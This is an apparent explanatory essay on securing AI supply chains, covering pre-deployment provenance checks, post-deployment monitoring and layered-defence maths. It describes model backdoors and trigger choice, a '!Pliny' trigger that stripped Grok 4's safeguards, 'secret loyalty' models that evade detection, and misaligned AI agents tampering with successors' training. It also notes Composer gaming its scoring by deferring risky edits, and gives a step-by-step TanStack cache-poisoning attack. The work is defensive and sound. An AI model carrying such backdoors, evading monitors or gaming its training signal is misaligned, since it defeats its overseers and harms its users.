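# Why AI supply chains need both pipeline controls before deployment and monitoring after it

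## What goes into an AI system and where it can be tampered with

An AI supply chain is everything that goes into a running AI system: training data, models, software packages, build systems, hosting and updates. Few organisations make all of these themselves. A company selling an AI product often starts from a model another company trained, runs it with software strangers wrote, and rents the computers. Anyone who can alter one of those parts can alter the product, and the seller may not notice.

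Defenders have two broad options, pipeline controls and post-deployment monitoring. The pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns data and code into a released model or program. Pipeline controls are the checks and protections defenders apply before a component or model goes into use. Post-deployment monitoring means watching the software, the infrastructure and the model's behaviour in real use to detect a compromise and act on it.

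Pipeline controls and monitoring both protect integrity, which means freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. Security specialists distinguish this from confidentiality, which means keeping secrets. Copying a company's model without permission breaches confidentiality but leaves the model unchanged, while altering it breaches integrity even if nothing is taken. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that governments and companies are paying more attention to theft but too little to tampering. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, theft of the model is no longer a concern, but tampering still is.

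### One coding assistant, step by step

Composer 2, a model that writes and edits computer code, is a convenient example because several of the firms behind it have publicly described their contributions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched it in March 2026. The company has released newer models since then, and it became part of SpaceX in August (Cursor, 2026), so the description below covers the arrangement in spring 2026.

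The raw data for a language model is a large body of text, much of it from the public web. People who write web pages and public code create that material, and the model developer's software collects and filters it. An attacker can therefore publish harmful examples without breaking into anything, or can break in and weaken the filters. Developers also set how much each kind of source counts, so an attacker who could edit those settings would change the resulting model without adding any documents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) gives the example of 80 per cent from high-confidence sources, 15 per cent from trusted news and 5 per cent from forums.

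**Pre-training.** A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Pre-training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had pre-trained and published. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and that Cursor chose it after testing its coding knowledge internally and considering how efficiently it runs. An attacker at this stage could change the data, the training code, the settings or a checkpoint (a saved snapshot of the weights), none of which Cursor controlled.

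**Further training.** Cursor then trained Kimi K2.5 on a large dataset, mostly code, and briefly fine-tuned it on specific coding tasks. Next, it used reinforcement learning. The model attempted tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, a scoring system graded each attempt, and training adjusted the weights to favour the behaviour that scored well. Cursor chose the data, tasks and scoring rules, so an attacker would have needed access to Cursor or one of its suppliers. Fireworks was one such supplier. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' hosted platform for reinforcement learning and for running the model.

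Models also sit in storage between these stages, often while one team hands them to another. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that loose permissions there could let an insider alter the weights and so affect every application that later uses them.

**Packaging.** To move a model, its developer saves the weights to a file. Some formats hold only numbers, but others can carry code that runs when a computer loads the file. Developers may also round the weights to save memory. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that the rounded model keeps its old name although its behaviour can differ. An attacker who controls the packaging step can add code or replace the weights.

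The usual protection is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. Changing one digit in the file changes the hash, so a recipient whose hash matches the publisher's can conclude that the file arrived unaltered. A digital signature also ties the file to the holder of a secret key, so the recipient can check who vouched for it. Neither shows what happened before the publisher made the file. With ordinary software, an outsider can in principle rebuild the program from its source code and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for models because two runs of the same training procedure, on the same machines, produce different weights.

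Developers who give away their models' weights mostly do so through a public hub, usually Hugging Face. The hub's operator controls the site but not what uploaders put in their files, so an attacker can upload a malicious model and wait for people to download it. In February 2024, researchers disclosed roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

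**Software packages.** Training and running a model both depend on a lot of code that other people maintain. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush thanks the teams behind PyTorch, Ray and ThunderKittens, and each of those projects can rely on others. Cesarano and Monperrus traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that companies use to build AI systems. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies. Counting indirect dependencies as well brought the total to 11,508 packages, and the whole stack came to about 392 million lines of code.

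A build system is an automated service that turns a package's source code into something users can install. An attacker who takes it over can insert code after the reviewers have finished, and the package will still carry a valid signature, as happened to the AI package LiteLLM early in 2026.

**Serving.** Serving a model means running it on the computers that answer users. Whoever operates those computers (Fireworks, in part, for Composer 2) could replace the weights with a poisoned set, and earlier checks on the training data would not detect the change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the weights in service with a trusted hash. An attacker could also alter the standing instructions that the model receives with each request, or the rule that determines which version of the model a request goes to, and the hash comparison would not detect either change.

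A related attack works through what the assistant reads. Composer 2 can search the web, and a web page can contain hidden instructions that mislead even a sound model without changing its weights or software.

**Updates.** Cursor has also described retraining Composer on its users' behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live sessions, turns users' reactions into scores, adjusts the weights, runs its tests and deploys the new version. Because users supply part of the training signal, a group of them acting together could try to steer it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a version of this attack in which people draw out bad answers and then rate them highly.

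Customers see very little of this chain. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did not mention that the model was built from Kimi, an omission that co-founder Aman Sanger called "a miss", as quoted in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Such poor visibility may well be normal. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by a British innovation company and an Oxford research centre, found that 78 per cent of workshop participants had only limited or partial sight of their organisation's AI supply chain. The survey had just 18 respondents, so the figure is only indicative.

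### Malicious code and learned behaviour

Tampering at any of these steps can produce code compromise or learned compromise. Code compromise is malicious code in a package or model file, which runs when someone installs or loads it. Learned compromise is malicious behaviour in the weights, which takes effect when someone uses the model.

A code compromise reached Cursor's users on 29 October 2026. For about eleven hours, the marketplace where they install add-ons offered a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic. The attack did not involve the model behind the extension. Cursor's *Security notice* gives an upper limit of 5,000 affected users. The added code collected details about each machine and tried to give the attacker a lasting remote connection. An extension runs with the permissions of the person using the editor, so a malicious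 one gets immediate access to local files, as Hall (2026) explains in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*. On most machines the attacker still could not have logged in, partly because the malicious code contained mistakes and partly because it lacked administrator rights.

Learned compromise involves no foreign program and usually takes the form of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In a separate essay, Banerjee describes a backdoor that arose by accident. A researcher who goes by the name Pliny the Liberator had posted on the social network X so many prompts for defeating AI safety rules that Grok 4, which was trained on X data, learned to associate the name with them, and typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove its safeguards.

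An attacker choosing a trigger has to weigh how much damage the backdoor can do against how easy it is to hide. A backdoor that fires in every American codebase would do enormous damage, but Banerjee thinks someone could quite plausibly run into it during testing. One that fires only on an obscure variable name is much easier to hide, but it affects only codebases that contain that name. This limit matters less to an attacker who has already broken into a few chosen targets and can add the name to their code.

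Checks that work on code may not work on model weights. With enough patience, a reviewer can read a package's code and work out what it will do. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that nobody can infer a model's behaviour just by inspecting its weights. A scanner that looks for malicious code in a model file may therefore work correctly and still pass a file whose weights contain a backdoor.

An attack that starts in code can end up in a model's weights. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a malicious package on a training machine could silently modify the training data. A backdoor in the weights could also do much of what a malicious package does if the model can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, as Composer 2 can.

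### What attackers want, and who they are

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity by purpose. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is easier to notice because performance tests should reveal a drop, although Banerjee adds that an attack could make the model worse at real work without lowering its test scores.

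Some forms of subversion are harder to detect than others. Testers can find a systematic political bias fairly quickly, because it shows up whenever they ask the model about politics. A backdoor can stay dormant through the same tests. The most extreme form is what Banerjee and Aarne call a secret loyalty, where the model works towards the attacker's goals across many situations, without needing a trigger, and adapts to avoid detection. They judged that models at the time of writing lacked the abilities this would take but might acquire them in the near future.

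They name four kinds of attacker:

- **Nation-states**, which have the money, the skill and a record of comparable operations. The authors consider them the most likely to try.
- **Insiders**, who already have access and know where the monitoring is weak. They range from junior engineers to executives who can override the controls.
- **Misaligned AI agents**, meaning AI systems with goals their developers did not intend. Such a system might tamper with the training of its successor, and companies that use AI to build AI give it the opportunity.
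- **Terrorist organisations**, which have fewer resources and would probably have to settle for crude methods such as poisoning public datasets.

The list of four attackers omits criminals, on the grounds that corrupting a model pays badly compared with ransomware or data theft. This is reasonable for learned compromise but not for code compromise, where the malicious package is often a means of data theft. The tampered LiteLLM release, for example, stole cloud credentials and access keys. A defender who used this list to plan for the whole supply chain would overlook people with an obvious motive to attack its software.

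### Where "before" ends and "after" begins

Deployment is when a component or model goes into use. The line between before and after deployment is clear for a program that ships once a year, but much less clear for Composer, which has a five-hour update cycle. Each new version is a new deployment with its own tests, and its training signal comes from monitoring the version already in use. This loop has let unwanted habits into the model even without an attacker. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer once learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the scoring did not penalize it for code it had not written. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the scoring.

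Providers can also deploy a new model to customers without their knowledge. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a company that builds a product on a model it reaches over the internet. The provider can replace the weights behind the same name, leaving the company with a product it never tested in that form. The company can restore its own earlier software but not the provider's earlier model.

Where the line falls also depends on which organisation draws it. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 as a finished product, which Cursor then used as the starting point for Composer 2. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Composer 2.5 started from the same checkpoint, so a hypothetical backdoor in Kimi K2.5 could have reached two generations of Cursor's product, unless the later training happened to remove it. Developers then use Composer to write code that goes into their own products.

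"Before deployment" and "after deployment" therefore have a definite meaning only for one version of one artefact (a package, a dataset or a set of weights) at one organisation. Cursor tested Kimi K2.5 before deploying it, but after Moonshot had deployed it. If Cursor had found something wrong, Moonshot's other users would already have been running the model.

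## The argument for two layers, with numbers

When an organisation decides whether to use a component, its pipeline controls together form a gate that either stops the component or lets it through. After that, only monitoring can catch a problem. Both layers take money and staff time, so the organisation needs a reason to use both.

Every check misses some real compromises, and the share it misses is its miss rate. For backdoors the rate may be high, since Banerjee and Aarne think that testing a model only by looking at its answers is unlikely to reveal one. Even a perfect pre-deployment check would not stop someone from swapping the weights on the serving computers afterwards.

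An attack that gets through the gate has passed every check in it, so repeating those checks achieves little unless something has changed, such as the file itself or the scanner's list of known malware. Otherwise, the defender needs evidence that was not available at the gate. In May 2026, for example, attackers hijacked the build process behind the TanStack software packages. The malicious versions carried genuine signed build records, so repeating the signature checks would not have caught them. But the packages had come from build runs that ended in failure, and SLSA, a project that sets standards for build records, points out that monitoring for this would have detected the attack within minutes.

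Monitoring alone, by contrast, acts only after use has begun, when some users may already have suffered harm. It also depends on records from the pipeline. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging who approved each deployment, what testing took place and how the model should behave. Defenders can check the weights in service only if someone recorded the hash of the approved ones. To roll back, they also need an earlier version that they trust.

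Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a fictional attack set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence poisons a coding assistant that most American software companies use. The developer discovers the poisoning nine months after release, far too late for an orderly recovery. By then the assistant has written nearly all the new code in those companies, and the companies have to rebuild years of software because they cannot tell the safe parts from the poisoned ones.

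So a defender needs both pipeline controls before deployment and monitoring after it. The value of monitoring depends on whether it catches the attacks that the pipeline controls miss, and the need for both layers does not guarantee that it will.

### How two reports make the case

Banerjee and Aarne set out four ways to protect a model's integrity: securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the finished model, and AI control. AI control means detecting and blocking malicious behaviour during deployment, on the assumption that the model may already be compromised. The idea comes from "zero trust" network security, in which a system keeps verifying every user and device, including those already inside the network. A model therefore still needs checking during deployment, even if it passed its tests beforehand.

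They want investment in all four methods at once because none gives complete protection alone. They also describe all four as significantly underdeveloped, and AI control as the least developed. Their argument is a good reason to build a second layer, but it doesn't show that an effective one already exists.

The other report is the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A 2025 update found that developers were adopting defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, to limit the damage when one safeguard fails. It concluded that combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards strengthens overall protection. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), adds that evaluations before deployment do not always predict how a system behaves in the real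 world, according to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. That is a reason to collect evidence after deployment even when nobody suspects an attack.

Much of the review's evidence concerns a different threat, though. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports the review's finding that attackers who get ten attempts to slip hidden instructions past a model's safeguards succeed about half the time. Those attacks do not tamper with the supply chain, so their success rates do not apply to supply chain attacks, although the case for layers is similar.

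### What a second layer is worth

"Everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth," according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The book's starting point is that if the layers fail independently, the chance of an attack getting past all of them is the product of their miss rates. A version for two layers that holds with or without independence is:

**chance that both miss = miss rate of the first × conditional miss rate of the second**

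The conditional miss rate is the share of compromises missed by the gate that monitoring also misses. It equals monitoring's overall miss rate only if the two layers are independent, meaning that monitoring is equally likely to miss an attack whether or not the gate caught it.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and the gate misses 10 per cent of them, so 100 get through. Suppose also that monitoring alone would miss 20 per cent of the 1,000. These rates are invented, and real ones could be much better or worse. If the layers are independent, monitoring misses 20 per cent of the 100 that got through the gate, so 20 attacks get past both layers. If the layers are not independent, monitoring might miss 60 per cent of those 100, and 60 attacks would get past both.

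It may look as though the second case quietly assumes a worse monitoring system, but both cases are consistent with the same 20 per cent:

| Attempts that monitoring would miss | Among the 900 the gate stops | Among the 100 the gate misses | Among all 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Layers independent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Misses overlap | 140 | 60 | 200 |

In the second row, monitoring does slightly better on the attacks that the gate would have stopped anyway, missing about 16 per cent of them, and much worse on the attacks that get past the gate. An overall miss rate of 20 per cent is compatible with monitoring missing anywhere from none to all 100 of the attacks that get past the gate. A supplier who advertises that a monitoring product catches 80 per cent of attacks therefore tells very little to a customer who already has a gate. To learn more, the customer has to measure the conditional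 miss rate directly by testing the two layers together.

Although 60 attacks still get through, monitoring stops 40 that the gate missed. Monitoring without a gate would have let 200 through. Because of the overlap, three times as many attacks get through both layers as would if the layers failed independently, but that is still fewer than would get through either layer alone.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) gives the same relationship with the overlap as a separate term. For two intrusion detectors, which look for hostile activity on a network, the chance that both miss the next attack is the product of their individual miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive when both detectors tend to miss the same attacks. In the example, the product is 0.02 and the covariance is 0.04, so the chance that both layers miss is 0.06, or 60 in 1,000.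 The correlation between the two layers' misses is only one third, so a fairly modest overlap is enough to triple the number of survivors.

### Why the misses overlap

The psychologist James Reason compared layered defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, and harm occurs when the holes in all the layers line up. In his model the holes open and close at random, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that this draws attention to chance rather than deliberate action. The model suits medical accidents better than sabotage, because an attacker looks for a path through the holes. Help Net Security mentions tests in which layered protections failed when attackers wrote prompts aimed at each filter in sequence.

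Holes in different slices can also have the same cause. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that Reason distinguished the active errors of front-line workers from latent failures such as poor management decisions. For instance, if a company lets one administrator account approve releases and edit monitoring logs, an attacker who steals that account gets past both layers.

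Misses overlap even when nobody is attacking, and the best evidence comes from software engineering. Some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and taking a majority vote. They usually calculated the benefit by assuming that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

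Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Their instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same one million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference version. Six versions never failed, and the others were each correct more than 99 per cent of the time.

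Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such cases. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. Several students made similar mistakes in the geometry, such as checking only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Each common mistake the researchers examined came from more than one university.

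Some supporters of the voting method criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* defends it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found a similar result. The agents were all given the same specification, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. If these programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but the researchers observed 429 such inputs. Many of the programs had used the wrong circle in a calculation about three points, and the mistake appeared in all three programming languages.

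Redundancy still helped in both experiments. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three versions deciding by majority in the 1986 experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions. With the AI-written programs, Ron and colleagues found that the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group. Voting removed most of the mistakes that only one program made, but it could not correct a mistake that two of the three shared.

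A security gate followed by monitoring differs from three programs taking a vote, so these ratios tell a defender nothing about the size of the overlap in a particular supply chain. The explanation for the overlap is more general. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a model on the idea that programmers are prone to introduce faults that make their programs fail together. As Littlewood and colleagues set it out, each input x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For any given input, two separately written programs fail independently, and the chance that both fail is θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the calculation has to average over all of them:

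**chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ**

The first term is what you would get by assuming independence. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than they would be if the programs failed independently, because when one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

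Littlewood and colleagues work through an invented example with five possible inputs, in which the average program fails 0.58 per cent of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail 0.0034 per cent of the time. In the example, both fail 0.37 per cent of the time, about 110 times as often. Once one program has failed, the other fails about 64 per cent of the time.

Attacks differ in difficulty too, and this alone could produce the 60 survivors in the earlier example. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attempts are well hidden and 900 are crude. The gate misses 70 hidden attacks and 30 crude ones, 100 in total. Monitoring misses 80 per cent of hidden attacks and about 13 per cent of crude ones, regardless of what the gate did, so its overall miss rate is still 20 per cent. Then 56 hidden attacks and 4 crude ones survive, 60 in total. The layers share no code, staff or data in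 this example, so their misses are correlated only because both layers have trouble with the same attacks.

Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extended the result beyond software and confirmed that deliberately different components could in theory do better than independent ones. Suppose monitoring missed 5 per cent of the hidden attacks and about 22 per cent of the crude ones. Its overall miss rate would still be 20 per cent, but only about 10 attacks would get past both layers.

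A defender should aim for that result but not assume it. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. Attackers can also change the mix of attacks after a defender has taken measurements, by sending more of the ones that get through.

### Where the argument weakens

Monitoring does little to limit harm that is complete before anyone can react. Malicious code can copy passwords within seconds of installation, and a developer who publishes a backdoored model cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. If all the harm happens before the alarm, the conditional miss rate is effectively 100 per cent however good the detector is, and all 100 attacks that pass the gate succeed.

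Defenders reply that the second layer can restrict a component as well as watch it. The AI control methods that Banerjee and Aarne describe include confining a model to narrow tasks and running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains any damage. Help Net Security reports that some teams also require a person to approve certain actions before an AI system takes them. These restrictions reduce the harm from undetected attacks. A late alarm also has some value, because the company can cancel the stolen passwords and warn people who have not yet installed the package. But none of this helps with copies of a model on other people's computers, so protection for publicly released weights depends almost entirely on the gate.

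The argument also fails if both layers rely on the same evidence. A gate and a monitoring system that use the same list of known malware will both miss anything not on it. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an attacker facing several redundant servers. Each extra server makes more work for the attacker if it has its own strong password, but almost none if all the servers contain the same flaw.

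Littlewood and Strigini propose "tailored diversity", which means making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. The best detector to pair with a gate may therefore be one with a mediocre overall score that catches the attacks the gate misses. To find it, a defender needs miss rates for each kind of attack, but they found that evaluations of intrusion detectors often reported only an average.

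Buying from different suppliers is a less reliable way to get this diversity. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government could buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check each other's work, so that a compromise at one developer would leave the others trustworthy. This is sensible protection against an attack on a single company, but it is weaker against mistakes the models share. Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation for 158 pairs of programs written by different coding agents, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

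Finally, a second layer may make people careless about the first. In the old debate over majority voting among versions of a program, Knight and Leveson recorded the argument that each version could be less reliable than a single version would need to be, because the vote would make up the difference. Someone had even suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. People were thus willing to plan for lower quality, but this doesn't show how often quality actually dropped.

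A little carelessness at the gate could cancel the benefit of monitoring. If monitoring misses 60 per cent of what passes the gate, and the gate's own miss rate slips from 10 to 17 per cent, about 102 attacks survive, slightly more than the original gate would have let through with no monitoring at all. If the layers were independent, the gate's miss rate would have to reach 50 per cent to cancel the benefit. (Both calculations assume that monitoring does no better on the additional attacks, which might be easier to spot.) A team that wrongly believes its layers are independent will therefore also overestimate how much it can safely relax the gate.

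*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security in AI agents, answers that layers complement one another and designers should not treat them as substitutes. For example, guardrails on a system's actions cannot fully undo earlier poisoning, and a system still needs limits on its actions even when its inputs are clean. A defender can set the gate's target as if there were no monitoring, and investigate every attack that monitoring catches as a failure of the gate.

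## Proving where software and models came from

The first checks before deployment test whether a file comes from its stated supplier and whether the supplier made it the way it claims. Origin matters more for a model than for ordinary software, because a reviewer who cannot tell from a model's weights how it will behave has to rely on knowing how the weights were produced. Security engineers call a record of that history provenance. An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact, such as which system built it and from which source. In May and October 2026, attackers got malicious software past such checks, and both affected projects published detailed accounts.

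### From recorded inputs to a running model

The procedure starts with a record of what goes in. For a package, developers record the exact revision of the source code and the version of every dependency. For a model, *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that they record the datasets and how the training run sampled from them, the training scripts, the software environment, settings such as the learning rate and random seeds, the type of chip, and the run's times, logs and output.

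Data is especially hard to trace because a website or data supplier can change its content without announcing a new version. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the software that collects the data can also change it. A new routing rule, for example, can alter the mix of a dataset even if the sources and the training code stay the same. A developer therefore needs a fixed snapshot of the data as well as a list of its sources.

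Next, the developer builds the artefact on a machine that only the declared inputs can influence. If one build can leave files behind for another, an attacker who gets into an unimportant build can reach an important one. The build system then hashes the output and signs an attestation containing the hash.

In-toto, one of two widely used tools for this step, is a standard format for attestations, which join a file's hash to claims about the file. Because the hash depends on the file's exact contents, nobody can move the attestation to a different file or substitute another file under the same name. A customer can therefore establish what the signer claimed about this particular file, though the claim may be false.

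Sigstore is a service that lets developers sign files without having to protect a permanent secret key. A person logs in with an existing account, or an automated job presents its own identity. Sigstore then issues a certificate that lasts only minutes and records the signature in a public log. The signature proves that someone in control of that account or job signed the file at that time.

A model often consists of many files, and an attacker might replace only one. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, offers a model-signing tool that hashes every file and signs the whole list. A recipient can then confirm who signed the files and that the set is complete and unchanged since signing, but the signature alone doesn't show how the model was trained.

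After the developer publishes the attestation, the customer has to check it at installation. SLSA recommends that customers require a particular build system and source as well as a valid attestation, because a stranger's signature on a malicious package can also be valid. Few organisations can check every dependency this way, including the indirect ones, so SLSA also provides for a trusted verifier that checks the full set and publishes one signed summary.

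Tan and colleagues propose a similar gate for models, which would allow, quarantine or block each artefact. An artefact with missing evidence would stay in quarantine until someone supplied the evidence. Their paper describes how to measure the gate's coverage, delays and false alarms but has no results yet, so the burden of running one is unknown.

The last step, after deployment, is to regularly compare the hash of the weights in service with the approved hash. Rounding or converting the weights for serving changes the hash, so the organisation has to approve the converted file as well as the original. The comparison should run outside the control of the people who operate the servers, since an attacker with their access could report the approved hash while running other weights. A customer who reaches a model over the internet cannot do the comparison.

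### What the SLSA levels add

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a customer can rely on a build record. At build level 2, a hosted service runs the build and authenticates the record, so the customer learns which repository (the project's store of source code) and build service the package came from. This defeats an attacker who uploads an impostor package under a familiar name, because the impostor has no record from the genuine repository.

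At level 3, the build service must also isolate builds from one another. One build must not be able to access the service's signing secrets, influence the environment of a later build, or put false entries in a cache (stored files that jobs reuse to save time) that another build uses.

According to SLSA, a customer who relies on a level 2 record trusts every developer who can influence the build, while one who relies on a level 3 record trusts the build platform. On GitHub, which stores source code and runs automated jobs on it, developers currently reach level 3 by calling a shared build script instead of writing their own. The customer then has to trust whoever controls that script.

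Neither level covers the quality of the source code. A level 3 service that receives malicious source code will build it as written and produce an accurate record of the build.

### Weights that are still changing

The developer hashes a finished model once, and any later mismatch is a reason for alarm. During training, however, the weights change at every step, so each checkpoint has a new hash whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

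A defender can hash each checkpoint when the training job saves it and check the hash again before another job loads it. This catches tampering in storage, but not malicious code that alters the weights or the data while the job is running, because the first hash is computed after the alteration.

A customer can't verify a model by repeating the training and comparing hashes, because honest runs produce different results. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore conclude that a matching hash provides no evidence about whether the attested procedure produced the checkpoint. Someone could repeat a short stretch of training and check whether the results are close, but a tolerance that allows for ordinary variation might also allow a small backdoor.

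They also doubt that SLSA and in-toto can represent how models descend from one another. A model may have several parents, randomness in how it was made, and contributors in different organisations. Composer 2 combined Moonshot's weights with Cursor's data and Fireworks' computers, so a full history would need attestations from all three firms. Tan and colleagues nonetheless build their scheme on in-toto. It would firmly bind a developer's claims to one set of weights, which is useful if the developer later has to answer for them, but it would not let outsiders confirm the claims.

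When a company releases new weights every five hours, as Cursor has described doing with Composer, each approved hash goes out of date within the day. People can't realistically review every release, so software has to approve them, and an attacker who takes over that software can add tampered weights to the approved list.

### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of open-source tools for building web applications. Developers install its packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. On 11 May 2026 an attacker used TanStack's own release system to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes, with valid attestations. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the public advisory, rates the severity at 9.6 out of 10. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the account that TanStack's Tanner Linsley wrote on the day of the attack.

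The attacker began on 10 May by copying TanStack's code to another account, under a name that would not appear in a search for copies. The next morning, the attacker proposed a harmless-looking change to the project. GitHub holds some automated jobs for a newcomer's proposal until a maintainer approves them, and it held one of TanStack's. But another job, which measured package sizes, used a setting that skips this approval. That job ran the attacker's code, which planted altered files in the project's cache.

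The job's author had foreseen some of the danger and meant to keep the job untrusted, with read-only permissions. But those permissions did not apply to the cache, which the job shared with the release system. Two minutes after the job saved the cache, the attacker removed the changes from the proposal and closed it. The altered files stayed in the cache for almost eight hours.

At about 19:15 UTC a maintainer merged an unrelated change, and a second one a minute later. Each merge started a release job that loaded the poisoned cache. The planted code then copied the token that the job uses to identify itself to npm, and published packages directly. The tests in both jobs failed, so TanStack's own publishing step never ran. The first batch reached npm at 19:20 and the second at 19:26.

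TanStack's release jobs requested a short-lived npm token when they needed one, so there was no permanent password for the attacker to steal. That is normally safer, but any code running inside the job could also request a token, and nobody had to review each publication.

When someone installed an affected package, the malware collected credentials for cloud services and GitHub, then tried to infect packages the victim maintained. The victims included OpenAI, and according to SLSA, the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

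TanStack's own systems raised no alarm. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* reports that outsiders found the attack within roughly 20 minutes. But Linsley's timeline puts the public report at about 19:50, 24 minutes after the second batch and 29 after the first. Linsley's summary and timeline also credit different outside researchers, possibly because more than one spotted the packages independently.

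### Was it really level 3?

Several reports described the malicious packages as carrying valid level 3 attestations. One of them, *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026), called this the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. If the packages had actually met level 3, the attack would be strong evidence against the standard's strongest guarantees.

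SLSA accepts that the attestations were valid but disputes their level. They contained the correct repository, build service and release script, and nobody could have told them from genuine ones. npm's built-in provenance meets only level 2. The build platform failed all three isolation requirements for level 3, because one job had poisoned another's cache, the attacker's code had persisted through that cache, and code in the build could reach the signing identity. SLSA concludes that true level 3 isolation would have blocked this route of attack.

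The SLSA project's argument is convincing, although the project has an obvious interest in defending its own standard. The attack depended on moving files from an untrusted job to a release job through a shared cache, which level 3 explicitly forbids. Kurmi similarly concludes that provenance confirms which pipeline made an artefact, but not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended.

Level 3 would have stopped this attack, but it would not have made TanStack's configuration safe. SLSA does not assess whether a project's jobs have safe triggers or more permissions than they need, so it does not cover the setting that let a stranger's code run without approval. An attacker could still exploit that setting in other ways, such as by stealing publishing credentials.

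A customer who checked that the packages came from the expected repository and build service would have accepted them, because both were correct. SLSA suggests an alert on failed jobs, which would have worked better. The first job failed eight seconds after its packages appeared on npm, so an immediate alert would have reached TanStack more than five minutes before the second batch and almost half an hour before the public report.

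According to SLSA, such an alert could have shortened the exposure window by hours, but the timeline supports a smaller reduction. TanStack had the report by 19:50 anyway, and much of the remaining delay came from an npm rule that stops maintainers from withdrawing a package that others depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to remove the files.

The alert would also have depended on the attacker's mistake of breaking the tests. Linsley counts this as luck, since an attacker who left the tests intact could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. TanStack's account suggests looking for publications that come from an unexpected step of the job. That rule would be more reliable, because it would catch code that bypasses the normal publishing step whether or not the tests pass.

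### Approval by several people

One remedy for TanStack's missing review is to require a second person to approve each release. LiteLLM, a package that lets programs call many companies' models through one interface, already required two parties for its releases when it was compromised in October. It had also tightened its security after a compromise in March.

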